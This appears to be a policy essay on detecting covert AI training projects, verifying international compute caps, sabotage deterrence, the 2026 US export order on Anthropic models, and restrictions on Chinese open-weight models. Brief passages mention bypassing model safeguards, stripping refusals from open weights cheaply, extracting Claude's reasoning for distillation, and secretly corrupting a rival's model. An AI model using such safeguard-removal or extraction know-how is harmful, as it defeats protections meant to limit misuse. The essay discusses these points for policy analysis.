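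Epoch AI has the best public map of large AI sites. It finds candidates in news reports and satellite images, then uses permits and company documents to estimate each site's power and computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. It started with 13 of the largest American sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The project concentrates on the largest sites and does not try to expose hidden ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing capacity, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

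Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would use about 26 kilowatts, about 20 times as much as an average American home. They would also run day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In a sample of 796 buildings, only 0.8% had such a steady load. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro found hidden users by comparing the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%.

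A large industrial site could mask a bigger load, but few use enough power. Parshall estimates that training a model with 10²⁷ operations over two years would take 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, though at 40% utilisation it would take about 40,000 H100s. Only around fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to mask 32 megawatts, so inspectors could visit all of them.

These methods work best for a government looking for a private project in its own country. A government hiding a project controls the electricity records that would expose it, and a foreign rival cannot inspect those records without an agreement. Parshall also leaves out power that never reaches the public grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that military ships already carry reactors that produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

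Power use can also show what a known data centre is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that, with the best disguise its researchers found, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day. The disguise also required 93% more computing to produce an equally good model, which would raise the chip count above from 29,000 to about 56,000.

### Chips and people

Inspectors could also use chip makers' sales records to follow each new chip from the factory, because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and their memory. Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million, which is still more than thirty times as many as the 100-day run needs.

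*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests adding customs data and records of large financial transactions. These would be good evidence of large chip purchases, but less useful for tracing where the chips went, especially after smuggling or resale.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has published one of the few numerical estimates of how much computing a state could hide. It considered a future deal between the United States and China, with China starting to divert chips a year before the deal. According to the result quoted by a reader in the discussion below *Plan A*, China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, at a time when the world would have far more chips than now. The forecasters say their intuitions differed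 and that they remain very uncertain.

A secret project may find it harder to hide its people than its chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Anyone involved might talk to a journalist or a foreign intelligence service, and outsiders would notice if some of them dropped out of public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The same clue would be weaker in AI, because the leading labs already publish little about their best methods.

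Informants have exposed programmes that other methods did not reveal. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning them, and Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, partly because it will flood other channels with disinformation.

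But a project can limit its staff to a few trusted people and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could reveal the project. Leading labs already report that AI writes most of their code, so this may happen soon.

A government would combine these methods. If three methods each had a 60% chance of finding a project, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). In practice the failures are linked, because a state that guards its project well makes every method less likely to work.

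### How inspectors could check declared chips

An agreement would make detection easier, because governments would have to declare their chips and let inspectors examine them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that each chip occasionally record the weights in its memory. The developer would also keep an account of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and check whether the training run described could have produced the recorded weights.

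The sample can be small because a large run leaves evidence on many chips. Suppose a fraction q of all declared chips holds evidence of a forbidden run. If inspectors examine s chips, the chance that they miss the run is (1 − q)ˢ. To catch it with probability p, they need:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Suppose the run uses 29,000 of the world's 10 million declared chips, or 0.29%. Shavit assumes that each chip makes a record every ten days on average, so about 5% of the run's chips would have made none after 30 days. About 0.28% of all declared chips would then hold a record of the run. For a 90% chance of catching the run within a month, inspectors would have to examine about 830 chips.

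Catching smaller runs takes many more inspections. Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year to catch runs of 10²⁵ operations on chips three times as fast. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The sampling works only if inspectors know about all the chips. Shavit notes that hundreds of thousands of older chips lack the necessary security features and that governments may not be able to find them. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared chips and finding undeclared ones as separate tasks, and warn that an agreement is only as reliable as the weaker of the two.

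Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, any one of which could in principle verify a whole agreement. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using these three quickly, but Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them. They consider satellite images a useful supplement but too easy to defeat to count as a layer.

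An agreement might also have to limit research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to verify such limits, some aimed at covert projects. Research would probably be harder to monitor than training, because a researcher can work out a new idea in a notebook.

### An agreement to cap training

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to register it.

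The cap is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, used about three times as many operations as the agreement would allow. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cap with other proposals that set bans at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, because many of those models' weights are already public.

A low cap on training compute makes violations harder to detect. At the speed used above, about 290 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days while drawing only 0.4 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detection is where such agreements would fail first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. A party that obeyed the agreement could then lose its lead to one that cheated.

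Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's run of 10²⁶ after about 2.6 years (ln 100 / ln 6).

Supporters reply that the agreement would restrict research as well as computing, so algorithms would improve more slowly. Parshall cites an assumption of 50% a year. At that rate, the cap would take about 11 years (ln 100 / ln 1.5) to weaken by the same factor of 100. Parshall's work on electricity also suggests that a government could find even 16 chips within its own country, if it had the legal power to use the data.

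A cheater would also have much less computing power than the rest of the world. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a country hiding about 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement the AI Futures Project proposes would let monitored projects continue, so the cheater would face strong competitors working legally. Under MIRI's plan everyone else would stop, so a small hidden project could matter more.

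The supporters' reply makes a fairly good case for a temporary cap, but not for a permanent one. Baker and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone could keep AI below a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They would use the time a cap provides to understand new abilities and prepare defences, much as Toner proposes. The agreement might not last long enough for that. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had major problems within a few years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026.

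### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that cannot agree to inspections might threaten each other instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which they compare to nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using methods that range from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

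*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threat might escalate. A state could begin with cyberattacks or by secretly corrupting the rival's model, and later destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Ideally, the threat alone would persuade each side to avoid provocative projects.

A threat of sabotage works only if the other side expects its project to be found and stopped. Suppose a government would gain G if its project succeeded and lose L if it were sabotaged, and the chance of sabotage is p. The project is worth attempting, on average, if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so deterring it requires p to exceed G / (G + L). If the gain is nine times the loss, a rival would need more than a 90% chance of finding and stopping the project, and no published evidence shows that anyone could be that confident about a well-hidden one.

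Mistakes would also be much more dangerous than under an inspection agreement. One published estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of 1,000 sites, that would be ten innocent ones. Inspectors could visit them and leave, but bombing one could start a war. Rivals may also disagree about when a project has become threatening enough to attack, because AI tends to improve in small steps.

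The reply is that states don't need perfect information, because AI projects are already exposed to spies and saboteurs. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes research that found neither American labs nor their data centres were secure enough to stop a capable state from stealing model weights. A foreign government that can steal the weights can presumably also learn what the model does. It could also begin any sabotage with a limited cyberattack, which is less likely than an airstrike to start a war.

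This answer is reasonable for large projects whose locations are known but weak for covert ones, because a rival cannot sabotage a site it has not found. Better security also has a drawback under this strategy. If the leading labs protected their weights as well as many safety researchers want, foreign governments would know less about their progress and might become more suspicious.

### Would limits on release drive work into secrecy?

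A limit on release does not by itself give a company much reason to hide a project. If a government banned downloadable weights, Moonshot could still sell access to Kimi and advertise its abilities. A ban on all sales of a model would remove the income that pays for a billion-dollar cluster, and most private companies could not continue for long without that income. A state could continue, because it can pay with taxes and use the model itself. A rich company might also continue if it could use the model to speed up its own research.

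Limits on training give developers a stronger reason to hide, because they forbid the work itself. A developer that wanted to exceed the cap in MIRI's agreement would have to do so secretly or leave the agreement.

Even without a hidden project, limits on release could leave outsiders knowing less about what models can do. AISI could measure how well Kimi K3 attacks computer networks because Moonshot had released it. China could keep its strongest models for its own agencies without breaking any rule. Foreign governments would then have to rely on intelligence and might assume the worst. American limits could likewise leave China knowing less. Speaking in April 2026 to the commission that had called for an AI Manhattan Project, Andrew Lohn said Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos gave China a new motive for theft. He said China could not test the model, so it would have to steal it to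 learn what it could do (Lohn 2026).

No public case shows a release restriction turning an open project into a covert one, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning about incentives. Developers and governments can reduce the risk by withholding a model while disclosing that it exists. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, although a rival would have had to take its published test results on trust. Tests by an institute that both sides accept would be more convincing, and neither side would have to give the other its weights.

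## Whether withholding models or restricting downloads slows their spread

A government worried about foreign AI projects has the most power over companies in its own country. It can limit who uses their closed models and try to stop them from publishing weights. Limits on closed models take effect at once, but trailing developers now tend to catch up within months. Limits on weights can work before publication if the government has power over the developer, but after publication they mostly affect people who obey the law.

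### Selling access while keeping the model

In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed *structured access*, in which developers let people use their models under controlled conditions instead of distributing them. ChatGPT and Claude's API both work this way. A developer can also offer different levels of access. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic require users to register for their best hacking models.

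Structured access does not stop a rival from building its own model, as several did after GPT-3, or from training on answers it collects from the restricted model.

Developers can make distillation harder, but the defences have drawbacks. Altering the record of a conversation helped distillers extract Claude's reasoning, and one of the defences Anthropic added in October 2026 stops customers from doing this. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged losing revenue and possibly disrupting honest customers. Anthropic also began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful.

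### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

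Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency raised concerns about ways to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence for particular transactions. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

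The order's legal basis was also new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It also treated use over the internet as an export, although in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had told companies the opposite about software that customers use remotely without receiving any code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

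On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored access to them the next day.

The order showed that a government can shut down a hosted model almost immediately, which it cannot do with downloaded weights. But the order also cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, including that of American defenders.

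The shutdown of Fable 5 probably did little to slow followers. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and it was offline for about half of that time. American security agencies nevertheless believe that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. If they are right, Moonshot had enough time to collect that data despite the shutdown. Lambert thinks Fable 5 had little effect on Kimi K3, in which case there was little copying to prevent.

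### Testing before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models. The framework would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concludes that the framework amounts to licensing in practice.

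OpenAI showed officials what its GPT-5.6 models could do and, on 26 June, released them only to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but the government had just shut down a competitor's models. The company called the restriction a short-term step, and by August GPT-5.6 Sol was generally available and in use at the security firm Calif.

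Advance testing can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still add safeguards or warn defenders. It cannot reveal much about models from companies that don't take part, including all the Chinese developers. The public also cannot judge how well the tests work, because in early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

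Whether delaying a model's release changes a follower's lag depends on whether the follower relies on that model. Suppose Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 October instead of 1 September. If Moonshot needed nothing from Fable 5.1, it would still have published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and the lag would have fallen from 64 days to 34. If Moonshot depended on Fable 5.1's answers, its release would also have been delayed by 30 days, and the lag would have stayed at 64 days.

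In the first case, attackers would get an unsupervised model on the same day as before, so the delay would help defenders only if some of them could use Fable 5.1 while the public waited, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview.

### Denying material to rivals or losing customers to them

Supporters of withholding models argue that rivals cannot copy a model without using it. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in September that distilling American models had made Chinese companies' development times "significantly shorter" and reduced their costs. If so, rivals should take longer to match a model that its developer keeps private.

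Mythos Preview provides a rough test of whether withholding a model slows the spread of its abilities. Anthropic never sold it to the public and gave access to only about 200 organisations. Five months later, an American frontier developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). That gap is within AISI's estimate of a four to seven month lag in hacking, which is based largely on models that people could buy, so withholding Mythos Preview did not visibly delay Z.ai.

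The test is imperfect, because Anthropic began selling Fable 5 in June and Z.ai could have learned from it. Z.ai might also have caught up faster if it had been able to query Mythos Preview from April. But the comparison does not support the idea that withholding a single model keeps rivals from matching its abilities for long, at least while its developer sells similar ones.

Opponents of withholding models say that it drives customers to rivals. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reported on 1 July that the American start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and that Coinbase and Shopify were also using Chinese models. But these companies wanted to cut costs, and Chinese models were already cheaper before the government withheld anything. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter had also grown quickly by late 2025.

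In October 2026, three months after Fable 5 returned, the three most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most customers do. Still, price explains the trend better than Fable 5's 18-day shutdown does.

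The greater harm to American companies from withholding models may be lost trust. A business that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has good reason to keep a downloadable model in reserve, even a slightly worse one.

The market argument is stronger for open weights. If American companies stopped publishing them, users who cannot train their own models would mostly turn to Chinese ones, and China's progress would probably continue, as an article in Just Security argues.

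A lab can limit distillation while still selling access to its model. Anthropic kept selling Claude while its October defences, by its own count, sharply cut the data that distillers collected. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as under pressure from these defences and the new limits on renting chips. If that pressure slows them down, the cause will be targeted measures that did not affect most customers.

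### Why export law stops at publication

American export rules generally do not cover software or technology that its owner has published for anyone to use and pass on. The government can require a licence before an American company sends closed weights to a customer abroad, but the rules no longer apply if the company posts those weights publicly on the internet.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on the spread of AI that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It kept an existing exemption for models whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold would not have covered them.

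The Commerce Department can make exceptions to the rule that exempts published material from export controls. It still controls certain files for 3D-printing guns, for example, even after someone has posted them online. A similar exception for model weights could require American developers to get permission before publishing. Khawam concludes that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The moment before publication is an obvious one, because a single company still holds every copy.

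A rule restricting downloads of model weights would probably end up in court. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. It investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program, PGP, spread around the world, then dropped the case in 1996. In a separate case in 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Model weights would be harder to defend as speech than source code, because people cannot read weights to learn how something works.

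If the government licensed downloads by country, developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access. Licensing would also do little about misuse by Americans, as another article in Just Security argues. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping export controls that don't work and relying more on the companies that provide access to models, but this would not cover models that people run privately.

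An article in Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks, as closed developers would have to. This requirement makes sense for dangerous material that a developer can leave out of the training text. It would help less where a developer relies on the model refusing requests, because users can remove refusals from an open model.

No American rule about exports can stop Moonshot from publishing, because it releases its weights from China.

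### What Washington has done about Chinese models

American officials have tried to discourage people from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises Axios's reporting that they preferred a "slower and more durable" approach over an outright ban. Most of their ideas had not taken effect by early December 2026.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist (the Entity List) | Require a licence to supply a listed company with American technology | Z.ai is on the list; officials have held off on DeepSeek |
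| Removal from civilian agencies | Stop agencies from buying or using a company's models | In force for DeepSeek |
| Pentagon ban | Bar models from at least ten Chinese developers, and models derived from them | Proposed in the Senate's defence bill |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar Chinese models from the whole federal government | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Public disclosure | Make companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use | Under discussion in November |
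| Liability for hosts | Make American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models | Considered, not adopted |

In June, a panel of government departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

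Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and American companies have used its models. This suggests that a listing does not effectively cut Americans off from a company's technology, although Axios reported that it would. The list restricts what Americans supply to Z.ai, not what they download from it. A listing can make it harder for a developer to buy chips and may scare off cautious customers, but it does not make the developer's published weights illegal to use.

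The DeepSeek order is the strictest measure in force. It dates from 24 July, but the government published it only in October. It also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) notes that agencies can request exceptions and that the order does not apply to national security systems. The order went to 102 agencies, but no public evidence shows that any of them was using DeepSeek, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In September, Reuters found that a government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, a use the order would not have covered.

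The Pentagon ban would go much further, because it covers models derived from Chinese ones through further training, compression, merging or distillation. Harvey's legal model Tenet would count, since it runs on Kimi K3's weights. Thinking Machines' Inkling might count too, because the company fine-tuned it on Kimi K2.5's answers. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the ban will take effect only if it is in the version that becomes law.

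Warnings are the mildest option. Besides the proposed disclosure rule, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Neither measure would stop a company that had weighed the risks and still preferred the cheaper model.

### The rules in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to document them for regulators and for businesses that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act waives the documentation duties for models released with public weights under a free, open licence.

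Developers lose this exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They then have to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they give the weights away. The threshold is a crude guide to danger, since Llama 3.1 405B is above it and DeepSeek-V3, which did better on most tests, is below it. The European Commission can partly correct for this by designating models below the threshold.

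Moonshot may not qualify for the exemption in any case, because Kimi K3's licence requires large businesses that offer the model as a service to make a separate agreement. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence is not free and open if it sets conditions based on the scale of use or requires separate commercial agreements.

The European Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the European market, but it can't withdraw copies that people already have. European rules also require developers to meet certain duties before release, and a company that wants European customers has a reason to comply.

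China's government has encouraged companies to publish model weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China, so they do not stop a company from publishing weights abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee sees this as an attempt to make other countries dependent. Chinese developers also have a simpler, commercial motive, because free weights attract users who might never have tried an unfamiliar company's paid service.

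Despite its enthusiasm for open models, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced ones, and in October it proposed an export ban on technology that uses AI to generate malicious software. It set a precedent in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of the app. Because Beijing can stop Chinese developers before they publish, it has more control over the supply of open weights than Washington or Brussels does.

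### If the United States banned Kimi K3

Suppose that in January 2027 the United States made it illegal for anyone in the country to use, host or distribute Kimi K3 or any model built on it. Congress would probably have to pass the ban. When President Trump tried to ban TikTok under emergency powers in 2020, judges blocked him, partly because the law granting those powers protects the exchange of "informational materials". Moonshot's users might argue that model weights qualify.

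American hosting companies would comply first. Hugging Face would delete its copies of Kimi K3, and cloud companies would stop offering it as a service. This would affect most ordinary American users, since few have the twenty or so large chips needed to load the model.

Large businesses would comply too, though the time and work involved would depend on how they use the model. The food delivery company DoorDash told the House investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, might take six months. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Harvey would have to rebuild Tenet on another model and retest it.

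Some companies would break the law without knowing it. Anysphere sold its Composer 2 coding model under its own name, and the public learned that it was based on a Moonshot model only after an outside developer discovered this. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the House report recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help honest suppliers comply, but a dishonest one could leave Kimi K3 off the list, and a buyer might struggle to prove the omission.

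People outside the United States would not have to comply with the ban. Chinese sites would keep offering the download, foreign cloud companies could keep running the model, and governments that had built on it could keep using it. The ban would also not affect the attackers it was mainly meant to stop. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the person who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

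An attacker who had saved Kimi K3's weights would need only somewhere to run them. Renting twenty chips would cost about $40 an hour at the rate DeepSeek assumed for its chips, $2 an hour each. An American cloud company might refuse to rent them if it knew what the customer was doing, but it usually doesn't inspect the software its customers run. The House committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent attacks in government tests.

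The ban would do more to reduce other risks. American businesses would no longer run agents on a model that might be easier for outsiders to hijack, and they would depend less on Moonshot for future versions. Moonshot would lose licence fees from large American hosts, but no revenue from companies like DoorDash and Airbnb, which told investigators they had never paid a Chinese model developer.

Restricting downloads would probably make American customers pay more, either for a closed model or for a weaker open one. Defenders could lose a cheap tool that attackers still had, unless the law exempted security research, as the China FIREWALL Act would. Researchers would need a similar exemption to study how Kimi K3 behaves.

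A ban on one model would also go out of date quickly. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro after 100 days, and the DeepSeek order was published almost that long after its original release date. Congress would have to name developers instead of models, as the Senate's defence bill does, and keep adding new developers to the list.
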